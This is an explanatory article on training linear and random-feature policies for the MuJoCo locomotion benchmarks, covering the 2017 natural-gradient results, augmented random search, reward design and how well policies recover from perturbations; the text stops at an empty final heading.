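# Linear and radial-basis policies in simulated locomotion, and how learned policies behave off their training trajectories

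## Background: simulated locomotion tasks, policies and trajectories

Reinforcement learning methods train a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, a simulator or a real machine responds, and the result receives a numerical reward. A training algorithm adjusts the controller to increase that reward. Much of the research on continuous control, where an action is a set of real numbers such as motor torques, uses a small group of simulated robots that walk, hop, run or swim. They are simulated in MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and collide.

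Six of these tasks recur throughout the literature on simple policies: Swimmer, Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. OpenAI released them in 2016 with Gym, a software library that gave reinforcement-learning tasks a common interface. The Farama Foundation maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024). In each task the robot has to travel forward as fast as it can. Controllers much simpler than a deep neural network can do this well, but a controller that does it well may still let the robot fall over at the first push.

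### One task in detail: HalfCheetah

HalfCheetah is a flat robot with a torso, a front leg and a back leg, and it runs in a vertical plane. At every time step the simulator passes the controller a list of numbers, called the observation. According to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page, this list contains eight positions (the height and pitch of the body and the angles of six joints) and nine velocities (the rates of change of those eight, plus the forward speed). It leaves out the distance travelled, so the controller cannot base its actions on how far the robot has run.

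For each observation, the controller outputs an action, here six torques between −1 and 1, one for each thigh, shin and foot. The simulator applies them for 0.05 seconds of simulated time and then produces the next observation.

A policy maps observations to actions. The simplest useful one is a linear policy, $a = Ws + b$, where $s$ is the observation, $a$ the action, $W$ a fixed matrix and $b$ an optional constant vector. For HalfCheetah, $W$ has 6 rows and 17 columns, so the controller has 102 weights and 6 constants. An RBF policy computes random sine features from the observation, which approximate a radial-basis-function kernel, and multiplies them by a matrix. A neural-network policy passes the observation through one or more trained hidden layers.

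The reward at each step is the forward speed in metres per second minus a penalty for effort, $0.1\lVert a\rVert^2$. Suppose the robot runs at 5 m/s with all six motors at half strength. The squared torques add up to 1.5, so the penalty is 0.15 and the reward is 4.85. Over 1,000 such steps, the rewards total 4,850. A rollout is one run from a starting state to the end, an episode is the simulated time it covers, and the return is the sum of the rewards in a rollout. A reported score of 4,850 on HalfCheetah is an average return over several rollouts.

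Each rollout begins with a reset, which draws a starting state from the initial-state distribution. HalfCheetah starts from a fixed pose with small random offsets in every position and velocity. Towers and colleagues distinguish two kinds of ending that the old Gym interface blurred together. Truncation is a time limit, 1,000 steps by default in all six tasks. Termination depends on the state and usually means that the robot has fallen. The distinction affects training because an algorithm that estimates future reward counts it as zero after a termination, but after a truncation has to estimate the reward the robot would have gone on to collect. HalfCheetah has no termination condition, so a cheetah that flips onto its back keeps collecting whatever reward it can until the time limit.

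### The six tasks compared

The table gives the default settings of the current version (v5), taken from the Farama Foundation's pages for *Swimmer*, *HalfCheetah*, *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Ant* and *Humanoid*. In the reward column, $v$ is forward speed and $a$ is the action. A constant at the front is a survival bonus, which the robot earns for each step it has not fallen.

| Task | Robot | Observation size | Action size | Reward per step | Termination condition | Starting-state noise |
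|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | Chain of three links in a two-dimensional pool | 8 | 2 | $v - 0.0001\lVert a\rVert^2$ | None | Uniform, ±0.1 |
| Hopper | One leg, moving in a plane | 11 | 3 | $1 + v - 0.001\lVert a\rVert^2$ | Torso height 0.7 m or less, torso tilt of 0.2 rad or more, or any other state value at or beyond ±100 | Uniform, ±0.005 |
| HalfCheetah | Torso with front and back leg, moving in a plane | 17 | 6 | $v - 0.1\lVert a\rVert^2$ | None | Positions uniform, ±0.1; velocities normal, s.d. 0.1 |
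| Walker2d | Two legs, moving in a plane | 17 | 6 | $1 + v - 0.001\lVert a\rVert^2$ | Torso height outside 0.8–2.0 m, or tilt above 1 rad | Uniform, ±0.005 |
| Ant | Four legs, moving in three dimensions | 105 | 8 | $1 + v - 0.5\lVert a\rVert^2$, minus a contact-force penalty | Torso height outside 0.2–1.0 m | Positions uniform, ±0.1; velocities normal, s.d. 0.1 |
| Humanoid | Two legs and two arms, moving in three dimensions | 348 | 17 | $5 + 1.25v - 0.1\lVert a\rVert^2$, minus a contact-force penalty | Torso height outside 1.0–2.0 m | Uniform, ±0.01 |

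Hopper's tilt limit of 0.2 radians is about 11 degrees, so training on the default task produces no experience of a hopper that leans further than that. The starting noise for Hopper and Walker2d is one-twentieth of HalfCheetah's. Time steps also differ in length between tasks, so 1,000 steps last 50 simulated seconds for HalfCheetah and Ant, 40 for Swimmer, 15 for Humanoid and 8 for Hopper and Walker2d. A humanoid that stays up for a full episode receives 5,000 points from its survival bonus even if it doesn't move forward, which makes its score harder to interpret.

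The version number matters when comparing results. Papers from 2017 used version 1, which Gymnasium no longer includes, according to the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* overview. Ant's observation had 111 entries in the old Gym documentation, 27 by default in version 4 and 105 in version 5, which drops six entries that were always zero. Humanoid's observation shrank from 376 entries to 348 for the same reason. Before version 5, Walker2d's right foot had a friction of 0.9, against 1.9 for its left, and Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid gave the survival bonus even on the step in which the robot fell. A Walker2d return from one version is therefore poor evidence about a return from another. HalfCheetah behaves identically in versions 4 and 5, so its returns can be compared between them.

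The simulated robots in these tasks date from around 2012, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, which announced the current version. Gymnasium's maintainers call the models unrealistic compared with actual robots and say that standard deep algorithms now solve even the most complex tasks. Researchers still use these models. *Minari* (2026), a collection of recorded rollouts, covers every MuJoCo task in Gymnasium on current versions. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses language models to evolve learning algorithms, runs five of the six locomotion tasks in version 5, omitting Swimmer. *K-PWM* (2026) fits predictive models to HalfCheetah, Hopper and Swimmer. *CFG-Policy* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for diffusion policies on five tasks in version 4, and *H^2MARL* (2026) reports results on Humanoid-v2, which has 376 observations. Because the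 versions differ, even papers from the same month may not be comparable.

He, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Mixture Policies in Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic*, took up a recurring question from older work, whether a more flexible policy is worth its extra complexity. They tested policies that can spread their probability over several distinct actions on seven Gym MuJoCo tasks and four other benchmark suites. These mostly performed about as well as ordinary single-peaked policies, with clearer gains in tasks whose rewards give less guidance.

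### Trajectories, limit cycles and basins of attraction

Walker2d's state at any instant is its full set of positions and velocities, and its trajectory is the sequence of states it passes through. When it walks at a steady pace, its state, apart from the distance travelled, returns to nearly the same values once per stride, so the trajectory roughly follows a closed loop.

A light nudge to the torso moves the state off the loop. The policy receives an unfamiliar observation and returns slightly different torques, so the next few strides look uneven. If the deviation shrinks from stride to stride, the robot is soon walking as before. A repeating motion to which nearby motions return is called a limit cycle. A harder nudge may start a stumble that grows until the robot falls. In that case, the nudge has pushed the state outside the basin of attraction, which is the set of states from which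 the robot returns to its gait.

Let $f$ be the physics and $\pi$ a deterministic policy. Each step applies the same map, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi(s_t))$, where $s$ is the full state. The limit cycle is a closed loop of this map that attracts nearby states, and its basin is the set of starting states whose trajectories converge to it. Both depend on $f$ and $\pi$. Two policies could walk with the same gait and earn the same return but have basins of very different sizes, because an undisturbed rollout only visits the loop and the path to it from the starting pose.

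An off-trajectory state is one that the robot can physically reach but that its trained policy rarely or never visits when undisturbed. To find out whether such a state lies inside the basin, one has to put the robot there and watch. Recovery means returning to the intended motion within a stated time after a perturbation. A walker that regains its gait will usually be out of step with an undisturbed one, so it has to be compared with the gait itself, not with where it would have been at that moment. A swimmer turned sideways might resume a perfect stroke but swim the wrong way. It has recovered a gait, but the reward counts only progress along one axis.

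### Three things called robustness

In this literature, "robust" refers to several abilities. One is the ability to recover from an unusual state, as just described, when the physics is normal and the sensors are accurate.

Another is tolerance of sensor errors, where the robot may be in an ordinary state while its policy receives wrong readings. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark built for such tests, models this with an "observation-disruptor" that alters the reading before it reaches the policy, and has separate disruptors for the executed action and the environment. A false reading and a real displacement can give the policy identical observations, but the policy should react to the displacement and ignore the false reading. Training a policy to respond gently to unusual observations could therefore plausibly help with noise and hurt with pushes.

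The last is tolerance of changed physics, where the rule that produces the next state changes and stays changed. The changes in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) are typical. Its altered versions of Hopper lower gravity from 9.81 to as little as 6.86 m/s², cut floor friction from 1.0 to 0.7 and lengthen the torso from 0.2 to 0.26. Under changes like these, a policy may have no gait that works, even if it could return to its old gait well under the original physics.

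Pushes don't fit neatly into one of these categories. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) groups external forces with changes in dynamics, which makes sense while the force acts. Once a brief push ends, though, the physics returns to normal and only the off-trajectory state remains. A short push is therefore best treated as a test of recovery, and a permanent sideways pull as a test of changed physics. Chen and colleagues tested 17 robust training methods across 273 perturbation settings and found that the kind of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well. A policy should therefore be called robust only to specified disturbances. *ControlHarbor* (2026), a benchmark in which AI coding agents design controllers, partly separates the categories. It includes one humanoid policy trained with altered physics and pushes, and a second trained with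 sensor noise and delay as well.

### The two questions of 2017

In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017), Aravind Rajeswaran, Kendall Lowrey, Emanuel Todorov and Sham Kakade raised two questions about the six tasks as a group. Todorov had led the development of MuJoCo, and Kakade had introduced the natural policy gradient, the training method they used.

The first question was how simple a policy can be and still solve these tasks. Recent successes had all used multi-layer networks, which made it hard to tell how much the network contributed and how much came from the training algorithm or the design of the task. Linear and radial-basis policies achieved scores competitive with those published for networks.

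The other question was whether a trained policy works away from its usual path. Rajeswaran and colleagues suspected that the tasks led to policies that did not. The robots came from model-based control, where a planner can recompute its actions from whatever state the robot is in. A trained policy has only its weights, which are shaped by the states it visits during training. Each episode starts with only tiny noise in the robot's state and ends at the first serious lean, so the policy visits a narrow range of states. Rajeswaran and colleagues called the results "trajectory centric". The walker walked very well from an upright start near its gait, but small perturbations made it fall, and it could not get up. The swimmer could not turn back after a change of heading.

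They also wrote that conventionally trained agents cannot recover from any perturbation, which is too strong if taken literally. Every Walker2d episode starts from a near-standstill with a slightly different pose, and a policy that scores well has to bring the robot from there into its gait, so its basin has some width. That width has to be measured separately from the return. In *Minari*'s Ant recordings, for example, the top-tier "expert" gallops fast but sometimes falls, while the lower-ranked "medium" agent walks quickly and stably.

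## Training a linear or radial-basis policy by policy gradient

Rajeswaran and colleagues trained their linear and radial-basis policies with the same version of the natural policy gradient. The algorithm runs the current policy, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, and changes the weights to make those actions more likely. This only works if the policy tries different actions in similar states, so it adds random noise to its output during training.

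### The two policies

The linear policy draws its action from a normal (Gaussian) distribution centred on a linear function of the observation:

$$a_t \sim \mathcal{N}(W s_t + b,\ \sigma)$$

Training adjusts the matrix $W$, the constants $b$ and the noise level $\sigma$. After training, the user can either keep sampling actions or drop the noise and apply the mean, $Ws_t + b$, and this choice matters when comparing scores.

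The RBF policy has the same form, $a_t \sim \mathcal{N}(W y_t + b,\ \sigma)$, but a vector of features $y_t$ takes the place of the observation. Feature number $i$ is

$$y_i(s) = \sin\left(\tfrac{1}{\nu}\, p_i \cdot s + \phi_i\right)$$

The policy computes each feature by taking the dot product of the observation $s$ and a random vector $p_i$, dividing it by a bandwidth $\nu$, adding a random phase $\phi_i$ and taking the sine. The entries of $p_i$ come from a standard normal distribution and the phases from a uniform distribution between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. These values stay fixed once drawn.

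Rajeswaran and colleagues set the bandwidth $\nu$ to roughly the average distance between pairs of observations. If $\nu$ were much larger, the argument of the sine would barely change as the robot moved, and the policy would behave much like a linear one. If $\nu$ were much smaller, the sine would go through several cycles between two similar observations, and what the policy learned in one state would not generalize to the next.

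The name "radial-basis" comes from a result by Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007). A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and the Gaussian or RBF kernel depends only on the distance between them. Rahimi and Recht's argument implies that, for $D$ features of this kind,

$$\frac{2}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} y_i(s)\, y_i(s') \approx \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert s-s'\rVert^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

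The product of two sines with the same random phase averages to half the cosine of the difference between their arguments. Averaging that cosine over normally distributed projections gives the Gaussian kernel. Two observations have a similarity of 0.61 when they are one bandwidth apart and 0.01 when they are three bandwidths apart. With 500 features, the approximation's typical error is about 0.04.

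Older RBF policies compute the kernel directly. For example, the policy in *Safe-To-Explore State Spaces* (2018) has a set of fixed centres, and each unit responds according to the distance between the input and its centre. The designer must choose where to put the centres, which gets harder as the observation grows. Random sines need no centres, but they share one bandwidth across all entries of the observation, so entries with a large numerical range, often the joint velocities, dominate the sum. Rahimi and Recht suggest rescaling the data first when a single distance scale does not suit every direction, but the 2017 formula does not include this step.

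The RBF policy is a two-layer neural network with sine activations. Its first layer holds the random weights and phases, and training changes only the second layer. The mean action is therefore still linear in the trained weights, so the linear policy's training formulas apply with $y_t$ in place of $s_t$. Rajeswaran and colleagues meant the features to enrich the linear policy slightly and considered the choice of the sine unimportant.

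### One update, step by step

Each iteration begins with a batch of rollouts in which the policy samples its actions. The algorithm then estimates the advantage of each action, which is the expected return after taking it minus the expected return from that state under the policy. A positive advantage means the action was better than average.

Estimating advantages requires a value function $V(s)$, a separate function that predicts the reward still to come. One estimate is $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. It uses only one observed reward, so it has little noise, but any error in $V$ affects it directly. Another estimate is the sum of all the rewards that followed, minus $V(s_t)$, which removes most of the dependence on $V$ but adds the noise of every later action. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) blends the two through a parameter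 $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. On a modified walker task, Rajeswaran and colleagues found that $\lambda = 0.97$ gave fast early learning, while values nearer 1 did better in the long run.

They fitted $V$ to the previous iteration's rollouts, because fitting it to the rollouts used to estimate the gradient would let it overfit their outcomes and bias that estimate.

With the advantages in hand, the algorithm estimates the gradient of the return with respect to all trained parameters $\theta$:

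$$g = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \hat{A}_t$$

For the linear policy, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to $W$ is $(a_t - Ws_t - b)\,s_t^\top/\sigma^2$. If the mean torque for HalfCheetah's back shin is 0.2, the sampled torque is 0.3, and the advantage is positive, the update from that step raises the weights on positive observation entries and lowers the weights on negative ones. This moves the mean torque in that state slightly above 0.2.

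Following $g$ directly treats a change of 0.01 in one weight as equal to a change of 0.01 in any other. But a weight that multiplies a large, fast-changing velocity affects the action far more than one that multiplies a small angle. The Fisher matrix measures these differences:

$$\hat{F} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)^\top$$

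The Fisher matrix $\hat F$ measures the size of a weight change by how much it changes the action probabilities. In the linear policy, the block of $\hat F$ for one motor's weights is close to the average of $s s^\top/\sigma^2$ over the visited states. Multiplying the gradient $g$ by the inverse of $\hat F$ therefore corrects for differences in scale between observation entries and correlations between them.

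The update moves the parameters in this corrected direction:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \sqrt{\frac{\delta}{g^\top \hat{F}^{-1} g}}\ \hat{F}^{-1} g, \qquad \delta = 0.05$$

The square root makes every step the same length as measured by $\hat F$. If the noise level stays the same, $\delta$ is approximately the squared change in the mean action, in units of $\sigma$, summed over the motors and averaged over the visited states. With $\delta = 0.05$, the mean action moves by about 0.22 noise standard deviations per update. If that change is spread evenly over HalfCheetah's six motors, the mean for each motor moves by about 0.09 standard deviations.

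Other sources define $\delta$ differently. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) includes a factor of one half in the constraint, so that $\delta$ limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Under that convention, the 2017 setting of 0.05 becomes 0.025, and using 0.05 unchanged makes the steps about 40 percent longer.

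The iteration ends by refitting the value function to the new rollouts. The matrix algebra takes little compute for a linear HalfCheetah policy, because $\hat F$ has about 108 rows. With 3,000 weights, $\hat F$ has nine million entries, and $\hat F^{-1}g$ is worth computing by conjugate gradients, an iterative method that does not invert the matrix. Rajeswaran and colleagues suggest about 20 conjugate-gradient iterations as a reasonable compromise on large problems.

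### Why simpler update rules did worse

Rajeswaran and colleagues first tried REINFORCE, which follows $g$ without the Fisher matrix. They found it very sensitive to its settings, especially the step size. In a later comparison using 300 random features, REINFORCE also learned less well than the runs that used the Fisher matrix.

Kakade's *A Natural Policy Gradient* (2001) gives a two-state example in which the plain gradient learns very slowly. The policy initially spends 80 percent of its time in the less rewarding state. The plain gradient weights learning in each state by how often the policy visits it, so the policy first gets better at staying in the less rewarding state. It then visits the other state even less and learns still more slowly there. The share of time in the better state fell from 20 percent to as low as one in ten million before the policy found the optimum. The natural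 gradient reached the optimum ten million times faster. Kakade computed the gradients exactly, so sampling noise did not cause the delay.

The update with the Fisher matrix, $\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \alpha \hat{F}^{-1} g$, still needs a step size, and a constant $\alpha$ is hard to choose. Because $g$ is proportional to the reward and $\hat F$ is not, multiplying all rewards by ten makes every step ten times longer. The right $\alpha$ also changes during training. In tests on modified swimmer, hopper and walker tasks, Rajeswaran and colleagues found that an $\alpha$ that suited one robot often made learning diverge on another (0.25 failed on the walker), while the same $\delta$ worked on all three.

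A step that is too long does more damage in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, because the next batch of data comes from the damaged policy, and gradient estimates for a poor policy are noisier. A drawback of the normalised rule is that its steps don't shrink with the gradient, so the policy moves just as far even when $g$ is mostly noise.

Current software still differs in how it sets the step size. OmniSafe, an open-source library, scales its natural-gradient step to a target KL divergence. Tianshou uses a fixed step size, 0.5 by default, but it also normalises the advantages by default, which removes the dependence on reward units. Such details can change results considerably. *Understanding the Effects of Second-Order Approximations in Natural Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared five ways of approximating the correction and reported gains of up to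 181 percent from properly tuned settings. A referee of the paper by Rajeswaran and colleagues asked whether small differences from earlier natural-gradient code explained why their linear policies did so much better than previous ones. Rajeswaran and colleagues partly answered this by testing $\lambda$ and the step rule, but they used modified tasks rather than the six standard ones.

### How many weights training adjusts

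The linear HalfCheetah policy has 108 trained parameters, including the constants. An RBF policy with 500 features has 500 × 6 + 6 = 3,006. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units has 5,702: 1,152 in the first layer, 4,160 in the second and 390 in the output layer.

The table gives the same count for the other robots. The observation and action sizes come from *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), except for Ant's 111 observations, which come from the old Gym version. The counts exclude the noise level and the value function, which are used only during training.

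| Task | Linear | RBF, 500 features | Network, 64 + 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 18 | 1,002 | 4,866 |
| Hopper | 36 | 1,503 | 5,123 |
| HalfCheetah, Walker2d | 108 | 3,006 | 5,702 |
| Ant | 896 | 4,008 | 11,848 |
| Humanoid | 6,409 | 8,517 | 29,393 |

Rajeswaran and colleagues wrote that the linear policies had orders of magnitude fewer parameters than networks. That holds for the smaller robots, but the linear Humanoid policy has over a fifth as many parameters as the network in the table, and more than the HalfCheetah network. A referee of their paper asked for the exact ratio between the linear policies and the networks they were compared with, but the paper does not give it.

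The number of trained weights in an RBF policy depends only on the number of features and motors, so a larger observation adds frozen weights but no trained ones. The HalfCheetah version stores 9,000 frozen random numbers as well as its 3,006 trained ones, so it takes up more memory than the network and is simpler only in having fewer parameters to train.

### The scores

The next table gives the final returns Rajeswaran and colleagues reported. "Sampled" means the policy acted with its noise, and "mean" means it acted without it. The last column shows neural-network policies trained with TRPO (trust region policy optimization). TRPO also follows the natural gradient with a normalised step, but shortens the step if the new policy would differ too much from the old one (*Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 overview of the field).

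| Task | Linear, sampled | Linear, mean | RBF, sampled | RBF, mean | Network (TRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 362 | 366 | 361 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,466 | 3,651 | 3,590 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,810 | 4,149 | 6,477 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker2d | 4,881 | 5,234 | 5,631 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 3,980 | 4,607 | 4,297 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 5,873 | 6,440 | 6,237 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

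When the RBF policy takes its mean action, it outscores the network on every task except Ant, which matches the paper's count of "five of the six". When it samples its actions, it outscores the network only on Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the last by 37 points. Rajeswaran and colleagues do not state whether the network scores come from sampled or mean actions. If they come from sampled actions, the fair comparison is with the sampled RBF scores, which are higher on three of the six tasks.

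The linear policy beats the network only on Swimmer. When it takes its mean action, its return is within 1 percent of the network's on Hopper and Humanoid, 92 to 94 percent of it on Ant and Walker2d, and 86 percent on HalfCheetah. The random features also help most on HalfCheetah, where they raise the mean-action return by 60 percent.

Swimmer is the exception. A linear policy with 18 trained parameters scored almost three times as much as the network. The difference must come from how the two were trained, because a network of ordinary size can closely approximate any linear function over the states a swimmer visits. Deep methods have since caught up. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists 347 as the top return on version 4 of the task.

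Rajeswaran and colleagues took the network scores from the OpenAI Gym website as it stood on 24 February 2017. They say they could train networks to match published results but used public figures for objectivity. The two columns therefore differ in tuning and implementation as well as in the policy. The HalfCheetah figure may also be a target rather than a measured average, because it is a round number and equals the task's official reward threshold, which Minari's *medium v0* page still lists as 4,800.

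The learning curves average three runs with different random seeds, and the table gives no measure of spread, so gaps of 17 points on Hopper or 42 on Humanoid don't show whether the linear policy or the network is better. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, warned that a few seeds cannot show how reliably a method finds good policies. The more basic finding, that a linear policy can reach a return of 4,000 on HalfCheetah, still holds because it requires only one such policy.

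### The speed of learning

Rajeswaran and colleagues also counted the episodes each policy needed to reach a threshold return.

| Task | Threshold | Linear | RBF | Network (TRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 325 | 1,450 | 1,550 | Not reached |
| Hopper | 3,120 | 13,920 | 8,640 | 10,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,430 | 11,250 | 6,000 | 4,250 |
| Walker2d | 4,390 | 36,840 | 25,680 | 14,250 |
| Ant | 3,580 | 39,240 | 30,000 | 73,500 |
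| Humanoid | 5,280 | 79,800 | 96,720 | 87,000 |

They conclude that linear and RBF policies learn faster than the network on four of the six tasks, counting each task where at least one of the two is faster. The linear policy is faster on Swimmer, Ant and Humanoid, and the RBF policy on Swimmer, Hopper and Ant.

The threshold is 90 percent of the linear policy's final score with sampled actions, so the linear policy always reaches it, but how hard it is for the other policies to reach varies widely by task. On Swimmer, it is two and a half times the network's final return. On HalfCheetah, it is barely half of the RBF policy's final return, so the 6,000 episodes cover only the early part of that policy's training. On Humanoid, the survival bonus can supply 5,000 of the threshold's 5,280 points, so Mania and colleagues used a threshold of 6,000 points instead. They estimated from the published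 curves that both the linear and RBF policies would need about 130,000 episodes to reach it.

The paper also reports that linear policies train "almost 20x" faster. The episode counts don't show a speedup that large. Where both methods reached the threshold, the largest gain was on Ant, where the linear policy needed a little over half as many episodes as the network and the RBF policy about 40 percent as many. The 20x figure presumably refers to computing time, which the table does not include.

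Networks now score much higher and learn much faster than they did in 2017. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) compares six recent methods after one million time steps, or 1,000 episodes on HalfCheetah. Their average returns on HalfCheetah range from 11,709 to 17,433, against 6,620 for the best policy of 2017. On Humanoid they range from 6,071 to 11,239. On Hopper, five of the six score below the 2017 RBF policy's 3,810, but that policy had trained for far longer. The recent results use version 4 of the tasks and the 2017 results use version 1, so the comparison is rough, but the gap on HalfCheetah is too large for that to matter much. After 2017, Mania and colleagues used random search instead of the policy gradient and found linear policies that averaged over 11,500 on version 1 of Humanoid, so the gap on that task is weaker evidence against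 linear policies than it seems.

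## Training a linear policy by random search

Random search adds noise to the policy's weights, whereas the natural policy gradient adds noise to the robot's actions and estimates which of those actions helped. Random search runs each altered copy of the policy for a whole rollout, records the return, and moves the weights towards the alterations that scored well. It needs no value function, advantage estimates or derivative of the policy. The policy is deterministic, so its score can be reported without choosing between sampled and mean actions.

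The method is at least fifty years old, and researchers in several fields have rediscovered it under different names. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used a version of it to train neural networks. Their version matched TRPO on the MuJoCo tasks with at most ten times as much data and could run on more than a thousand parallel workers. A year later, Mania and colleagues combined this kind of search with the linear policies of Rajeswaran and colleagues and called the result augmented random search (ARS).

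### The ARS update

ARS starts from a weight matrix $M$ filled with zeros. In each iteration it draws $N$ random matrices of the same shape, called directions, whose entries come from a standard normal distribution. For each direction $\delta$ it runs one rollout with the weights $M + \nu\delta$ and another with $M - \nu\delta$, where $\nu$ sets the size of the perturbation. It then ranks the directions by the better of their two returns, keeps the best $b$, and updates the weights:

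$$M_{j+1} = M_j + \frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma_R}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\Big[r(M_j+\nu\delta_{(k)}) - r(M_j-\nu\delta_{(k)})\Big]\,\delta_{(k)}$$

Here $r$ is the return of a rollout, $\alpha$ is the step size, $\delta_{(k)}$ is the direction ranked $k$-th, and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the $2b$ returns in the sum.

Suppose ARS tries two directions and keeps both. The first gives returns of 120 with the plus sign and 80 with the minus sign, and the second gives 95 and 105. The four returns average 100 and have a standard deviation of 14.6. The differences are 40 and −10, so the weights change by

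$$\frac{\alpha}{2 \times 14.6}\,(40\,\delta_1 - 10\,\delta_2) = \alpha\,(1.37\,\delta_1 - 0.34\,\delta_2)$$

The weights move substantially along the first direction and slightly against the second. If ARS had kept only one direction, it would have chosen the first, because its higher reward was 120 and the second's was 105. The rewards 120 and 80 differ by 40 and have a standard deviation of 20, so the weights would have changed by $2\alpha\,\delta_1$.

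For HalfCheetah, Mania and colleagues used $\nu = 0.03$. With 17 inputs scaled to a standard deviation of 1, a perturbation of that size typically changes each torque by about 0.12, on a scale from −1 to 1. The perturbed policy runs for the whole episode, so its return includes the effect of the same perturbation on every stride.

If ARS keeps all directions and leaves out $\sigma_R$, it reduces to basic random search. On average, the basic step follows the gradient of a smoothed return, which is the average return of policies close to the current one. Random search therefore also climbs a gradient, but estimates it from returns alone.

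### What each addition does

Dividing by $\sigma_R$ limits the step size. As a humanoid improves, a small change in its weights is more likely to make it fall early, so the returns within one iteration vary more. Mania and colleagues found that without the division, the steps at iteration 300 would have been a thousand times larger than at the start. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), which published the work, worried that nearly equal returns would make $\sigma_R$ tiny and the step huge. The step stays bounded, though, because the differences in the sum shrink along with $\sigma_R$. One drawback is that the step can be just as long when the returns differ only by luck. With a single direction, as Mania and colleagues used for Swimmer, the weights always move by exactly $2\alpha\,\delta$ towards the perturbation with the higher return, however small the difference.

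The second addition is normalisation. ARS keeps a running mean and standard deviation for every entry of the observation, and feeds the policy the normalised values. This corrects for differences in scale between entries, as the Fisher matrix does for the natural gradient, but it ignores correlations between them. The trained policy is still linear in the raw observation, plus a constant that depends on the means. Anyone who saves the weights also has to save the means and standard deviations, because the weights alone don't reproduce the policy.

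Mania and colleagues could not train a linear policy for Humanoid until they normalised the observations. Recht recalls in a blog post that Mania and Guy had tried many settings and couldn't get the humanoid to do anything interesting. Mania then noticed that many deep reinforcement learning papers normalised their observations, and did the same. With that one change, the same search reached returns above 11,000. The earlier failure could easily have been mistaken for evidence that Humanoid needs a neural network.

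The last addition drops the worst directions. If both returns for a direction are poor, it isn't worth moving the policy either way along it, and the difference between the returns mostly adds noise. Mania and colleagues had no theory for this step, but they pointed out that it cannot hurt once the number of directions kept is tuned, because keeping all of them remains an option.

The table shows how many episodes each version needed to reach the thresholds from 2017, except on Humanoid, where the threshold is 6,000. Every ARS version in the table divides by $\sigma_R$. The second column gives the number of directions and the number kept for the full version.

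| Task | Directions (kept) | ARS, scaling only | With normalisation | With normalisation and selection | Natural gradient, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 (1) | 100 | 427 | 427 | 1,450 |
| Hopper | 8 (4) | 89,493 | 3,013 | 1,973 | 13,920 |
| HalfCheetah | 32 (4) | 10,240 | 2,720 | 1,707 | 11,250 |
| Walker2d | 40 (30) | 392,000 | 89,600 | 24,000 | 36,840 |
| Ant | 60 (20) | 101,066 | 60,533 | 20,800 | 39,240 |
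| Humanoid | 230 (230) | Not reached | 142,600 | 142,600 | About 130,000 |

Normalisation cut the number of episodes needed to reach the threshold by a factor of 30 on Hopper but quadrupled it on Swimmer. Selection mattered most on Walker2d and Ant, where it cut the number by a factor of about three to four. The full version reached the threshold sooner than the natural gradient with a linear policy on every task except Humanoid. The TRPO network was faster than the full version on Walker2d, where it needed 14,250 episodes.

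These counts leave out tuning. For Walker2d, the search grid has four step sizes, four perturbation sizes, four numbers of directions and three values of $b$, which gives up to 192 combinations. Mania and colleagues ran each combination with three seeds and reported the best.

### Removing the survival bonus

With the default reward, ARS found policies that stood still for a thousand steps. Mania and colleagues therefore subtracted the survival bonus during training on Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, and restored it when they measured the final scores.

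In Humanoid, ignoring effort and contact penalties, a policy that stands still for 1,000 steps collects 5,000 points, all from the survival bonus of 5 points per step. One that lunges forward at 2 m/s and falls after 200 steps collects 7.5 points per step, or 1,500 in total. The search therefore moves away from the lunge, although it is the first sign of walking. Without the bonus, standing would score 0 and the lunge would score 500.

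Mania and colleagues guessed that the task designers had added the bonus to help stochastic policies, whose noisy actions keep the robot moving anyway. A deterministic policy can collect the bonus by standing still. Removing it weakens the penalty for falling, because the robot then loses only the distance it would have gone on to cover. It also means that ARS trained on a different reward from the methods in the comparison, even though the final scores use the same one.

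Software users can easily forget to cancel the survival bonus. Stable-Baselines3, an open-source library of reinforcement learning algorithms, has a setting for this in its ARS code, but it is off by default. The default perturbation size is 0.05, which is larger than any value Mania and colleagues tried, and by default the code uses all the sampled directions in each update. A user who runs it unchanged on Humanoid may well get a robot that learns to stand rather than walk.

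### Best returns and computing time

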